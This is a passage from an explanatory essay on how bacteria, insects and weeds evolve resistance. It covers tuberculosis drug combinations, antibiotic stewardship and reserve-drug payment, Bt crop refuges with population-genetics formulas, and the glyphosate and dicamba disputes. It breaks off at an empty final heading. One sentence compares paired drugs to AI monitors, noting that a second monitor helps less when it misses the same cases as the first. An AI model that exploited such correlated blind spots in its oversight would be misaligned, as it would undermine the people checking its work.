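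Within a few years Crofton's team in Edinburgh was reporting cure rates of 100% for tuberculosis of the lungs, which not long before had killed half of the people who developed it. For some time other doctors did not believe the figures. Crofton attributed earlier failures to resistance, which arose when doctors prescribed poor combinations of drugs or patients did not take them. Patients were also treated with bed rest and chest surgery, and *Unravelling the 'Tangled Web'* (2015), a history of British tuberculosis care, criticises accounts that leave these out. Bed rest probably contributed little, because Scottish doctors tested it alongside drug treatment in a randomised trial and found no evidence that it helped.

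### Why two drugs work better than one

Suppose that a diseased lung contains 10⁸ tuberculosis bacteria, and that one bacterium in 10⁶ resists the drug isoniazid and one in 10⁸ resists rifampicin. These are round textbook figures for two of the main modern drugs. If the two kinds of resistance are independent, the expected numbers of resistant bacteria are:

$$\text{isoniazid:}\quad 10^8 \times 10^{-6} = 100$$

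$$\text{rifampicin:}\quad 10^8 \times 10^{-8} = 1$$

$$\text{both:}\quad 10^8 \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{-6}$$

A patient who takes only isoniazid therefore starts with about 100 bacteria that the drug cannot kill. With rifampicin alone, patients start with an average of one such bacterium, and about 63% would have at least one. With both drugs from the start, only about one patient in a million would have a bacterium that survives both.

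The drugs have to be given together. Imagine a doctor who prescribes isoniazid alone and adds rifampicin when the patient gets worse. The 100 resistant bacteria need only 20 doublings to return to their original number:

$$100 \times 2^{20} \approx 10^8$$

All of the new bacteria resist isoniazid, so the patient is in effect taking rifampicin alone, and about one of the bacteria will also resist rifampicin. Giving the two drugs one after the other instead of together has made a doubly resistant infection about a million times more likely. This is why specialists avoid adding a single new drug to a treatment that is failing.

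Russell, Kass and colleagues (1959), in *Combined Drug Treatment of Tuberculosis*, applied this reasoning to streptomycin and isoniazid in patients at a Denver hospital. The standard treatment now combines isoniazid, rifampicin, pyrazinamide and ethambutol. *Addressing the Challenges of Tuberculosis* credits rifampicin and pyrazinamide with shortening it to six months. The extra drugs also give some protection to patients infected with a strain that already resists one of the others.

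### When the calculation fails

The number of bacteria that survive both drugs depends on *q*, the share of isoniazid-resistant bacteria that also resist rifampicin:

$$\text{expected survivors} = 100 \times q$$

If resistance to the two drugs is independent, a bacterium that resists one has the same chance of resisting the other as any other bacterium, so *q* is 10⁻⁸. This is a good approximation in tuberculosis, because the bacteria become resistant through separate mutations and hardly ever exchange genes. Many other bacteria do exchange genes. If one plasmid carries resistance to both drugs, almost all the bacteria that resist one also resist the other, and *q* is close to 1. Any pair of safeguards depends on independence in the same way, so a second AI monitor adds less protection if it tends to miss the same cases as the first.

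Even when resistance to each drug arises independently, a combination can fail to prevent resistance if the drugs do not act on the same bacteria at the same time. Velu, Andrews and colleagues (1960) gave streptomycin and pyrazinamide daily for up to a year to 20 Indian patients whose tuberculosis had persisted despite earlier treatment with isoniazid and PAS. Ten became free of detectable bacteria, most of them very quickly. Doctors stopped treatment in seven patients after eight to ten months because the disease was still active. In the patients who did badly, the number of bacteria fell and then rose again, and the bacteria were highly resistant to streptomycin. Pyrazinamide works mainly in acidic surroundings, so streptomycin was probably acting alone in much of the lung. The same problem arises when a patient stops taking one drug because of its side effects. Manufacturers now put several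 tuberculosis drugs in one pill partly for this reason.

### Harm from killing harmless bacteria

Besides promoting resistance, antibiotics can make patients vulnerable to infection. The gut contains trillions of bacteria that compete for food and space, and a course of antibiotics can kill enough of them to let *Clostridioides difficile* multiply. The spores of this bacterium survive the drugs, and its toxins inflame the bowel. Some patients have only mild diarrhoea, but the infection kills thousands of people a year in the United States, most of them elderly.

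An experiment in Fleming's Nobel lecture showed how penicillin can help bacteria it does not affect by suppressing their competitors. He grew staphylococci on a disc of paper with a violet bacterium that penicillin does not affect. Where there was no penicillin, the staphylococci stopped the violet bacterium from growing. Near the mould, penicillin suppressed the staphylococci and the violet bacterium grew thickly. Fleming presented this as a demonstration of how microbes inhibit one another and did not connect it with patients.

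*C. difficile* infection is a second-order harm of antibiotics, because it would be rare without them. It usually affects the patient who took the drug, though spores also spread to others in the ward. Doctors treat it by stopping the original antibiotic where they can and giving another that does less damage to gut bacteria. When the infection keeps coming back, they can restore the missing bacteria with material from a healthy donor's stool.

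### How many people die of resistant infections

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* gives the most thorough estimates, based on 520 million records from hospitals, laboratories and other sources. It counts deaths in two ways. Deaths attributable to resistance are those that would not have happened if the same infection had responded to the drugs. Deaths associated with resistance are all deaths from resistant infections, including those of people who would also have died of a susceptible infection. The associated deaths include the attributable ones, so adding the two would count people twice.

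| | 2021 | Forecast for 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable to resistance | 1.14 million (1.00 to 1.28) | 1.91 million (1.56 to 2.26) |
| Associated with resistance | 4.71 million (4.23 to 5.19) | 8.22 million (6.85 to 9.65) |

A widely quoted review, set up in 2014, projected that resistance could cause 10 million deaths a year by 2050. The newer forecast for attributable deaths is less than a fifth of that. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) gives a total of 39 million deaths between now and 2050, or about 1.5 million a year on average, which matches the attributable count.

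Between 1990 and 2021, deaths attributable to antibiotic resistance more than halved among children under five but rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over. The fall among children was largely because vaccines, clean water and better care prevented many infections. Two-thirds of these deaths in 2050 are likely to be among people aged 70 and over, so part of the forecast rise comes from people living longer.

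The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* drew on more than 23 million confirmed infections. According to *WHO*, a news report from the American infectious disease centre CIDRAP, about one in six of the infections from 2023 was resistant, and resistance had risen since 2018 in over 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug that WHO monitors, by an average of 5 to 15% a year. Resistance is much more common in some hospital infections. *Current State of the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance*, citing the same WHO report, reports that 44.8% of *E. coli* and 55.2% of *Klebsiella pneumoniae* were resistant to third-generation cephalosporins, a common choice for severe infections.

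Those percentages may be too high. Many doctors send a sample to a laboratory only when a patient is very ill or a treatment has already failed, and resistant infections are more common in such cases. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* states that 48% of countries did not report to WHO in 2023 and that about half of those that did lacked the systems to produce reliable data. The upward trend is more convincing than the level, since a constant bias would not produce a rise.

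### Lives lost and lives saved

There is no good estimate of how many lives antibiotics have saved worldwide, because improvements in food, water, housing and vaccination reduced deaths from infection over the same decades. Still, antibiotics have clearly done more good than harm. Without them, every bacterial infection would be as hard to treat as a resistant one. Most of the 1.14 million deaths attributable to resistance therefore count as lost benefit, since a patient with the same infection in 1930 would have had no better chance.

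Some deaths from resistant infections would not have happened without antibiotics. Surgeons and cancer doctors now perform treatments that were once too dangerous, and a patient who catches a resistant infection in hospital might not have been there otherwise. Giske, Diaz Högberg and colleagues (2026), in *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030*, warn that some resistant strains of *Klebsiella* increasingly carry genes that also make them more dangerous. *C. difficile* infections are another harm of antibiotic use. Even together, these harms are small compared with the benefits of antibiotics in treating tuberculosis, pneumonia and infected wounds.

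A more useful comparison is with a world where people had used the same drugs more carefully. Many of the deaths attributed to resistance would then count as avoidable, but nobody can say how many, because some resistance would have arisen even with the most careful use.

Too little antibiotic use also kills people. In 2019, bacterial infections killed about 8.9 million people, and 1.27 million of those deaths were attributable to resistance, so roughly 86% would have happened even if every bacterium had been susceptible. Some of the people who died got no antibiotic, or got one too late. Global burden estimates suggest that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, though that figure covers much more than antibiotics. New drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, whose outer membrane keeps many antibiotics out, could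 prevent 11.1 million deaths from resistance over the same period. Cutting antibiotic use everywhere would probably do more harm than good in countries where people still die for lack of them.

### Prescribing fewer antibiotics

In hospitals, antibiotic stewardship is the effort to give antibiotics only to patients who need them, in the right dose and for no longer than necessary. This reduces the selection pressure for resistance. It can also reverse some resistance, because resistant bacteria often grow slightly more slowly than susceptible ones without the drug, though further mutations may remove that disadvantage.

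The European Union has set targets for both antibiotic use and resistant infections, with 2019 as the baseline. Giske and colleagues, who work for the EU's disease control agency, report progress to 2025:

| | Change, 2019 to 2025 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic use per person | −5.0% | −20% |
| Bloodstream infections with methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) | −19.0% | −15% |
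| Bloodstream infections with cephalosporin-resistant *E. coli* | +16.4% | −10% |
| Bloodstream infections with carbapenem-resistant *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | +72.0% | −5% |

Carbapenems are powerful antibiotics that hospitals keep mostly for infections that resist other drugs. In the last row, antibiotic use fell by 5% while recorded resistance rose by 72%. This is weak evidence against stewardship, because the cut was small and hospitals increased their use of broad-spectrum and last-resort drugs, which matter most for *Klebsiella*. Resistant strains also spread between patients and between hospitals, whatever any one doctor prescribes, and stopping that takes clean hands, isolation rooms and quick laboratory tests. Hospitals taking more blood samples could explain some of the recorded rise, but probably not most of it.

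England provides better evidence that stewardship can work. From the mid-2000s its hospitals sharply reduced their use of fluoroquinolones, a group of broad-spectrum antibiotics, and *C. difficile* infections fell steeply. Nearly all of the fall was in fluoroquinolone-resistant strains. Hospitals were also cleaning wards more thoroughly, but cleaning should have reduced susceptible strains just as much, so the change in prescribing explains most of the fall.

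Antibiotic stewardship needs testing, because a doctor who does not know which bacterium is causing an infection will tend to choose a drug that kills many kinds. According to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026), 173 countries say they have developed a plan against resistance, up from 79 in 2017. Only 22% of countries say their plan is both funded and fully implemented, and only 36% have a national laboratory that can test for all the bacteria and fungi on WHO's list.

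### Cycling and mixing

Doctors in intensive care cannot cut antibiotic use much, because their patients are too ill to wait for treatment, but they can vary which drugs they use. Under cycling, doctors throughout a unit prefer one class of antibiotic for several weeks and then change to another, hoping that bacteria resistant to the first class will die out while it is out of use. Under mixing, doctors change class from one course of treatment to the next, so patients in neighbouring beds are often on different drugs.

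Van Duijn and colleagues found no significant difference between cycling and mixing in a 2018 trial in eight European intensive care units. Each unit used both policies for months at a time, in random order, and the researchers regularly tested patients for resistant Gram-negative bacteria. There is still a good theoretical argument for mixing. During each phase of cycling, a strain that resists the current drug can spread from bed to bed and encounter the same drug everywhere, while under mixing it will often reach a patient whose antibiotic can kill it.

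Eight units are too few to rule out a small difference. The result is still unsurprising, because both policies used the same classes of drug on the same kinds of patients, so the total selection pressure stayed much the same. Rotation also does little against bacteria whose plasmids protect them from several classes at once. Farmers can counter resistance in insects by leaving some fields untreated as refuges, but no doctor would leave a sick patient untreated to preserve susceptible bacteria.

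### Reserve drugs and how to pay for them

WHO divides antibiotics into three groups. It advises doctors to use Access drugs first, Watch drugs more sparingly because bacteria become resistant to them more readily, and Reserve drugs only when other treatments fail. The idea of holding drugs back dates to the 1940s, when some British doctors advised saving streptomycin for a crisis. In the EU, Access drugs made up 62.5% of antibiotic use in 2025, against a target of 65%.

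When cephalosporins fail, doctors turn to carbapenems, which are held in reserve, and the extra use selects for carbapenem resistance. Deaths attributable to that resistance rose from 127,000 in 1990 to 216,000 in 2021. Marc-Alain Widdowson of WHO's European office said in Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026) that once carbapenems fail too, doctors have little left except a few last-resort drugs, which tend to be costly and which some countries cannot get. Even a new drug may be of little use. Giske and colleagues note that more and more resistant strains make an enzyme called NDM, and that many recently approved antibiotics work poorly or not at all against these strains.

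Reserve drugs are also hard to sell profitably by the dose, because doctors should prescribe new antibiotics as little as possible. Achaogen, an American company, won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following year. Investors concluded that such drugs were a poor investment, and several large drug companies had already left the field.

One remedy is to separate payment from sales. In 2022 England's health service began paying a fixed annual fee for two reserve antibiotics, regardless of how much its doctors use them. The company gains nothing by promoting the drug, and the hospital has no financial reason to use it or avoid it. A flat fee removes the kind of incentive that undermined the HFC-23 credits, which let plants earn more by producing more of the waste they were paid to destroy. Officials still have to decide what a drug is worth while it is held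 in reserve, which is hard. If they set the fee too low, companies will not develop new antibiotics.

England buys only a small share of the world's medicines, so its fee can't support a new antibiotic by itself. Other countries would have to pay similar fees, and each has some reason not to, since a new drug will probably reach its hospitals whoever paid for the research. The fee also doesn't limit use of the drug in other countries. If doctors there prescribe it freely, infected travellers can bring resistant strains to English hospitals.

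## Insecticides, Bt crops and herbicide-tolerant crops

Insects and weeds evolve resistance to poisons much as bacteria do to antibiotics. Farmers can slow this with a refuge, an area without the poison where susceptible insects survive and dilute resistance in the population. The United States required refuges when its farmers first planted Bt crops, which make their own insecticide. India also required them, but farmers rarely planted them, and China never required them. The same pest has therefore been exposed to the same kind of crop under very different conditions in the three countries.

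### DDT

DDT came into wide use in the 1940s. It was cheap, seemed safe for people and kept killing insects for weeks after one spraying. Some older insecticides were already failing. A US Department of Agriculture timeline starts with a resistant fruit-tree pest in 1908 and lists codling moths that withstood arsenic sprays by 1928. Experimenters bred DDT-resistant houseflies in 1946, and resistance appeared outside the laboratory in Italy and New York the following year. By December 1951, according to the National Academies, the problem was serious enough for a national symposium.

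DDT also caused pest outbreaks by killing the insects that ate the pests. The cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect, reached California from Australia in the 1860s and attacked citrus trees until growers brought in two of its natural enemies, a ladybird and a parasitic fly. ScaleNet, a database on scale insects, summarises a 1947 report that DDT eliminated both enemies from the orchards and the scale broke out again. Similar outbreaks still follow the use of some newer insecticides in the San Joaquin Valley, according to UC IPM, the University of California's pest management service.

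Around 1945, some entomologists warned that DDT would kill helpful insects along with harmful ones, and that spraying apples against codling moth could allow other insects to become major pests.

### A toxin inside the plant

The bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) makes proteins that kill particular groups of insects. Growers have sprayed Bt for more than 80 years, but sprays coat only the plant's surface, and some of the worst pests feed inside. Larvae of the pink bollworm, a moth, eat the seeds inside the cotton boll, out of reach of most sprays and natural enemies. In the 1990s, seed companies put the bacterial gene into cotton and maize so that the plants make the toxin in their own tissues.

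*Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Bt protein kills. When a larva eats the plant, enzymes in its gut cut the protein down to an active toxin. The toxin attaches to receptors on the cells lining the gut, mainly a protein called cadherin. Several toxin molecules then form a pore in the cell membrane. Charged particles and water flood in, the cells burst, and the larva starves or dies of infection. A bollworm with misshapen cadherin can survive because the toxin doesn't attach properly.

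The toxin does not harm people or most other insects, and it reaches only animals that eat the crop. Farmers could therefore spray less and keep more of the pests' natural enemies alive. The need was urgent in China, where a different moth, the cotton bollworm, had cut average cotton yields by more than 40% in the 1990s (Meng, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Three Decades of China's Bt Cotton*). By 2019, farmers in 18 countries were growing Bt cotton on 25 million hectares, 77% of the world's cotton area.

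A toxin present in every leaf all season selects for resistance much more steadily than an occasional spray. Models published in 1997 predicted resistance in as few as three years, according to slides by the entomologist Bruce Tabashnik of the University of Arizona (Tabashnik (2025), in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops*).

### How a refuge delays resistance

Suppose a single gene determines whether an insect can live on a Bt plant. Every insect has two copies of the gene, one from each parent. Let *q* be the share of copies in the population that are resistant, and *R* the share of larvae that hatch on refuge plants, which contain no toxin. If adults mate at random, a fraction *q*² of larvae carry two resistant copies, 2*q*(1 − *q*) carry one, and the rest carry none.

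In the simplest case resistance is fully recessive, which means that only larvae with two resistant copies survive on Bt plants. The survivors come from two places. The refuge contributes *R*, and a share *q* of their gene copies are resistant. The Bt crop contributes (1 − *R*)*q*², and all of their copies are resistant. Dividing the resistant copies by all the copies gives the share in the next generation:

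$$q' = \frac{Rq + (1-R)q^2}{R + (1-R)q^2}$$

With a 20% refuge and one resistant copy in a thousand, this is

$$q' = \frac{0.2 \times 0.001 + 0.8 \times 0.000001}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.000001} \approx 0.001004$$

Resistance therefore rises by only 0.4% in a generation, although four-fifths of the larvae ate the toxin. Only one larva in a million has two resistant copies, so insects from the refuge outnumber survivors from the Bt crop by 250,000 to one. The refuge works because a resistant moth almost always mates with a refuge moth, and the Bt crop kills their offspring, which inherit only one resistant copy each.

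The calculation changes sharply if one copy gives some protection. Let *h* be the share of one-copy larvae that survive on Bt plants:

$$q' = \frac{Rq + (1-R)\,[\,q^2 + hq(1-q)\,]}{R + (1-R)\,[\,q^2 + 2hq(1-q)\,]}$$

If a fifth of the insects with one resistant copy survive (*h* = 0.2), *q* rises 80% in one generation, from 0.001 to 0.0018. While resistance is rare, nearly all resistant copies are in these insects, so slight protection for them matters more than complete protection for the few with two copies. The table gives the rise in *q* over one generation from the same starting value.

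| Refuge | Only two-copy larvae survive on Bt | 20% of one-copy larvae survive too |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.4% | 476% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 80% |
| 70% | 0.04% | 9% |

Repeated for a 20% refuge, the calculation gives about 260 generations before most insects carry two resistant copies if resistance is recessive, and about 12 if a fifth of one-copy larvae survive. The pink bollworm has five generations a year in Arizona, so this would take about half a century in the first case and under three years in the second. With no refuge and full recessiveness, *R* is zero and the first formula gives *q'* = 1. The crop kills all but one larva in a million, but the survivors and all their descendants are resistant.

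Plant breeders want the crop to make far more toxin than it takes to kill an ordinary larva, because a dose that also kills insects with one copy of the resistance gene makes resistance recessive in practice, even if the gene is not recessive at lower doses. *Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* (Gassmann, 2021) gives the working definition of a high dose as 25 times the amount needed to kill a susceptible pest, or enough to kill 99.99% of susceptible pests.

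The model leaves out that insects do not mate at random across a whole district, that several genes can affect resistance, and that resistant insects often grow less well on ordinary plants, which helps the refuge delay resistance.

### The count of resistant pests

Tabashnik and his colleague Yves Carrière have kept a tally of how pests respond to Bt crops, in which each case is one pest species facing one Bt toxin in one country. In *Surge in insect resistance to transgenic crops and prospects for sustainability*, they call resistance "practical" when more than half the insects in some population are resistant and the crop controls the pest less well in the field.

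*Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) covers 73 cases from the first 25 years of Bt crops. Practical resistance had evolved in 26 of them by 2020, up from 3 in 2005. In another 17, monitoring had found an inherited drop in susceptibility that did not yet affect the crop, and the remaining 30 showed no drop. A later study, *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* (2025), reports at least 31 cases of practical resistance. In the 16 cases known in 2016, resistance had taken about five years to develop on average, according to Courthouse News.

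The running total of failures cannot fall, so its rise alone does not mean that Bt crops are getting worse. Comparing failures with successes is more informative, because the difference between them fits the model. Among single-toxin crops, resistance was recessive in six of the nine cases where less than 1% of insects were resistant, but nonrecessive in all five cases of practical resistance. The sample is small, and entomologists chose which pests to study.

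### Pink bollworm in three countries

The pink bollworm offers a better test because the same species met much the same toxins in the world's three largest cotton producers.

| | Cotton without Bt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, 1996 to 2005 | More than 25% | No resistance, then eradication |
| Yangtze valley, China | 13% in 2007 to 2009, more later | Slight resistance, then recovery |
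| India | 6% in 2019; the rules required 20% | Widespread resistance to both toxins |

Arizona was a risky place to try Bt cotton because the bollworm feeds mainly on cotton there, the crop soon covered more than half the fields, and laboratory strains from the state showed that the insect could become resistant. But the crop killed virtually every susceptible larva and resistance was fully recessive, as the model requires. Growers also planted the refuges. *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries* reports that 70 to 100% of Bt fields, depending on the region, complied with the refuge rule, which set a legal minimum of 5%.

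From 2006 the EPA let Arizona growers stop planting refuges, because an eradication programme was using sterile moths instead. Aircraft had released 11.4 billion of them by 2014, so a resistant moth that emerged from a Bt field would almost certainly mate with a sterile one and leave no offspring. Between 2010 and 2018, inspectors opened 86,413 bolls of ordinary cotton and found no larvae. The agriculture department declared the insect eradicated from the cotton-growing areas of the continental United States in 2018. Insecticide use on cotton fell by 82%, according to Tabashnik, though the moths and other measures contributed to this as well as Bt cotton.

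India approved Bt cotton in 2002. Researchers found resistance to its toxin, Cry1Ac, in bollworms collected in Gujarat in 2008. Cotton with a second toxin, Cry2Ab, had gone on sale in 2006, but by 2015 resistance to both toxins was widespread. The government required farmers to plant at least a fifth of their cotton without Bt, but most did not.

Another possible explanation is that Indian bollworms had more genetic variety, including more resistance genes, because the species probably originated in or near India and invaded America and China later. Fabrick and colleagues found that resistance to Cry1Ac came from changes in the same cadherin gene in Indian fields and in American and Chinese laboratory strains, and that resistance to Cry2Ab also had a shared genetic basis. They concluded that management made the difference. Their findings show that American bollworms could evolve the same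 resistance, but not how common resistance genes were at the start in each country, so India's farmers may have had a harder task as well as smaller refuges.

In India, the cotton bollworm has not evolved practical resistance to Bt cotton. It also eats many other crops, which contain no Bt toxin and probably act as an unplanned refuge.

Farmers in China created a refuge without being told to when they began sowing second-generation seed from crosses between Bt and ordinary cotton, because the seed was cheaper and yielded well. About a quarter of the plants grown from it lack the toxin. Laboratory tests found a small rise in resistance between 2008 and 2010, which reversed between 2011 and 2015 as the mixed seed spread.

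A refuge can reverse resistance only if resistant insects pay a price for it. Let *c* be the share of two-copy larvae that die on ordinary cotton because of their mutation, and *s* their survival on Bt cotton, relative to a susceptible larva on ordinary cotton. If one-copy larvae gain and lose nothing, resistance declines whenever

$$(1-R)\,s < R\,c$$

Resistance declines if *s* is less than about 0.15 times *c* when 13% of the cotton is ordinary, or less than a third of *c* when 25% is. Raising the refuge from 13% to 25% therefore more than doubles the range of *s* over which resistance declines, which fits what Fabrick and colleagues report from more detailed models of the Yangtze valley.

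Cheap mixed seed also avoids the problem that has defeated refuges elsewhere, that a refuge costs its owner something but protects everybody. Bt cotton lowers pest numbers in neighbouring fields too, so a grower with a refuge loses less than one might expect. Using 16 years of data from six Chinese provinces, Wan, Huang and colleagues (2012), in *The Halo Effect*, found this reduction for pink bollworm on ordinary cotton.

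### Western corn rootworm

The western corn rootworm is a beetle whose larvae eat maize roots. Rootworms cost American farmers about $2 billion a year. Bt maize designed to kill them went on sale in 2003 and made up more than 45% of the American maize crop by 2009. That year, farmers in Iowa saw heavy root damage in Bt fields, and tests confirmed that the beetles were resistant.

Gassmann's review describes how the model's assumptions failed. None of the toxins reaches a high dose, so larvae with one copy of a resistance gene survive. Resistant versions of the genes made up 5 to 20% of copies from the start, not the one in a thousand the model assumed. Adults move only about 40 metres a day and females often mate close to the plant they grew up on, so beetles from a block of refuge maize seldom meet resistant ones. Many growers also did not plant the required refuge.

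With those starting frequencies, a 20% refuge and a one-copy larval survival rate of one fifth, the second formula predicts that most beetles will have two copies after three to six generations. Rootworms have one generation a year, and the first failures came after six years. The agreement is partly luck, because nobody measured the one-copy survival rate that the calculation assumes, but no plausible rate would have given rootworm maize decades of protection.

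From 2011, seed companies sold bags with non-Bt seed already mixed in, so farmers could not skip the refuge. The mixture also meant that resistant and susceptible beetles emerged close enough together to mate. By then resistance was well established in parts of Iowa.

Farmers could also have starved the beetles by growing another crop every other year, because the larvae survive almost entirely on maize. Growers in Indiana, Michigan and Ohio commonly rotate crops this way, yet they bought rootworm-resistant seed at nearly the same rate as growers further west, who plant maize year after year. Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025) reports an analysis of 12 years of trials in ten states, in which rootworms reduced yields by 47.5 bushels an acre in western states between 2014 and 2016 but by only 8.5 in eastern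 ones. The eastern farmers were paying for protection they mostly did not need, and their overplanting helped the beetles become resistant, which made the seed less effective for farmers who did need it. Beckwith's *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt* puts the lifetime loss at $1.6 billion.

Many of these growers lost money themselves, unlike patients who take an antibiotic just in case, who mostly harm other people. Seed companies bundle traits, so a farmer who wants the highest-yielding variety often has to buy the rootworm toxin trait too. Equally good seed without the toxin would have helped, at no cost to the growers who chose it.

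### Adding a second toxin

When a plant makes two toxins, each can kill insects that are resistant to the other, much as two tuberculosis drugs each kill bacteria resistant to the other. This works if both toxins are still effective when farmers start using the pair and if resistance to one does not bring resistance to the other.

Tabashnik contrasts Australia with the United States. Australian growers planted cotton with Cry1Ac from 1996 and kept 70% of their cotton as refuge. In 2004, while their pests were still susceptible to both toxins, they switched to two-toxin cotton without a period of overlap. The pests remained susceptible, and in 2016 most growers added a third toxin. American growers could plant as little as 4% refuge. Their main bollworm, *Helicoverpa zea*, was resistant to Cry1Ac by 2002, and one-toxin and two-toxin cotton overlapped for eight years. The insect now resists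 both toxins. The two countries have different bollworm species, so refuges may not explain the whole contrast, but neither country's cotton delivered a high dose of Cry1Ac against its bollworms. The 4% and 70% rows of the table show how much a large refuge can achieve even without a high dose.

The American mistake was repeated with rootworm maize. Three of its four Bt toxins are so alike that beetles resistant to one generally resist the other two. When companies paired one of these three with the fourth, the plants relied mostly on the fourth for protection, and by 2017 some Iowa beetles resisted all four. The newest maize adds a strand of RNA that switches off a gene the beetle needs. The 2025 rootworm study pooled 998 measurements from field trials and found that this maize suffers more root damage where beetles already resist its Bt toxins. The beetles show no strong cross-resistance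 to the RNA, so the damage is greater because the toxins provide less protection.

### Mirid bugs in China

Mirid bugs are sap-sucking insects that the Bt toxins in Chinese cotton do not affect. They were minor pests of cotton while farmers sprayed heavily against bollworms, because the sprays killed them too. When farmers planted Bt cotton and sprayed less, the bugs multiplied in the cotton and spread to other crops.

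*Mirid bug outbreaks in multiple crops correlated with wide-scale adoption* (Lu and colleagues, 2010) tracked the bugs in field trials over ten years in northern China. Their numbers rose with the region's share of Bt cotton, and the rise was linked to reduced spraying. According to *Bt cotton linked with surge in crop pest*, ten million small farmers in the region grew nearly three million hectares of Bt cotton among 26 million hectares of other crops, including the fruit, vegetables and cereals that the bugs later damaged.

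The ten-year correlation could be misleading, since weather and cropping also changed. The mechanism makes the link convincing, though, because cotton had worked as a trap where bugs from elsewhere flew in and died in the spray. The later *Landscape Effects on the Abundance of Apolygus lucorum in Cotton Fields* argues that cotton is still partly a trap because it receives more spray than neighbouring crops, and that the recent decline in cotton growing has reduced this effect, but it rests on a single year of data.

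This harm differs from resistance because Bt cotton kept killing its target pest while mirid bugs took that pest's place. In Graham and Wiener's terms, it is partly a transfer from cotton growers to fruit and vegetable growers. Farmers sprayed against the mirid bugs in response, and *CarE1 and GST1 Are Involved in Beta-Cypermethrin Resistance in Field Populations* reports that some populations now resist the sprays.

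### Glyphosate and resistant weeds

A herbicide-tolerant crop can survive a particular weedkiller, so a farmer can spray a whole field after the crop has come up and kill only the weeds. Glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, kills almost any green plant by blocking an enzyme that plants need to make certain amino acids. Crop scientists engineered soybeans, and later cotton and maize, to produce a bacterial version of the enzyme that glyphosate hardly affects.

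American farmers began planting glyphosate-tolerant soybeans in 1996. Glyphosate was cheap and could replace several other herbicides. Because farmers no longer needed to plough weeds under, many stopped ploughing, and this protected the soil from erosion. But glyphosate worked so well that on a great many fields farmers used no other weed control, year after year and often in every crop of the rotation. Weed scientists had known for decades that weeds could become resistant to herbicides.

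Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing pigweed, is the most damaging resistant weed in the American South. It can shade out cotton, and one plant can produce hundreds of thousands of seeds. Many resistant plants carry extra copies of the gene for the enzyme that glyphosate blocks, so they make more enzyme than the spray can disable. Pollen carries the trait to other fields, and seeds travel on farm machinery.

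Bt-style refuges would do little here. Farmers will not leave a fifth of a field to pigweed, because its seeds would cause trouble for years. Refuges would also slow resistance less, because a plant can inherit enough extra gene copies from one parent to survive. If plants that inherited resistance from one parent survived as well as those that inherited it from both, *h* would be 1, and resistance would become about five times as common in a generation even with a 20% refuge.

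### Dicamba

Seed companies responded with crops that tolerate dicamba as well as glyphosate. Dicamba is an older herbicide that kills broad-leaved weeds, including pigweeds. If weeds already resist glyphosate, only dicamba of the two still controls them, so they can evolve resistance to it too, as tuberculosis bacteria can when doctors add one new drug to a failing treatment.

Spraying dicamba can also harm neighbours' crops. Droplets can blow off the field during spraying, and dicamba later evaporates from leaves and soil, particularly in hot weather, and drifts as vapour. Soybeans without the tolerance gene are extremely sensitive to it. Growers who fear drift can protect their crop by buying tolerant seed too, which increases sales of the seed that caused the problem and encourages more spraying.

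Federal courts have twice struck down the approvals for spraying dicamba over growing crops. An appeals court did so in 2020 because the EPA had understated the risks. On 6 February 2024 a federal court in Arizona cancelled the replacement approvals, mainly because the agency had not properly asked for public comment. The products had no approval for the 2024 and 2025 growing seasons, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. The manufacturers Bayer, BASF and Syngenta applied again.

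The EPA approved dicamba for a third time on 6 February 2026, exactly two years after the Arizona ruling (Jenkins, *EPA Green Lights OTT Dicamba Again*, 2026). It justified the approval by saying that cotton and soybean growers lack other ways to control resistant weeds. The approval lasts two growing seasons. Growers may apply half as much dicamba a year as before, in no more than two sprayings over the crop (EPA, 2026), and new rules limit spraying in high heat. The agency found no unreasonable risk if users follow the label, but acknowledged that dicamba can damage neighbouring fields if users fail to control it (Chemical Processing, *EPA Restricts Herbicide Use for Cotton, Soybeans*, 2026).

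Growers and environmentalists both objected. The American Soybean Association (2026) went to court over some of the conditions. The Center for Biological Diversity (*Documents*, 2026) published records obtained through a lawsuit, which indicate that the EPA offered Bayer a choice of restrictions in 2025 and that the final rules closely resemble the ones Bayer picked. Regulators need to talk to manufacturers about what is workable, so the contact alone proves little, but the company with the most to gain helped set the limits on a product that mainly endangers other people's crops.

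The EPA says it will review damage reports after the 2027 season and could withdraw the approval, according to RFD News' *EPA Greenlights Over-the-Top Dicamba Use Through 2027*. A short approval followed by a review is close to what Collingridge recommended. It is uncertain whether the agency would act on bad results, since farmers will have bought seed and planned their weed control around dicamba, and the resistant pigweed will still be there.

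Glyphosate is more legally secure than it was a year ago. Thousands of people had sued Bayer, which owns Roundup, for failing to warn that the herbicide might cause cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency judged in 2015 that glyphosate probably causes cancer, while the EPA considers this unlikely. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that state law cannot require companies with an EPA-approved label to add warnings (Martin (2026), in *Court Decision Boosts Clarity on Roundup Use*). The ruling did not resolve whether glyphosate causes cancer.

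### Net effect

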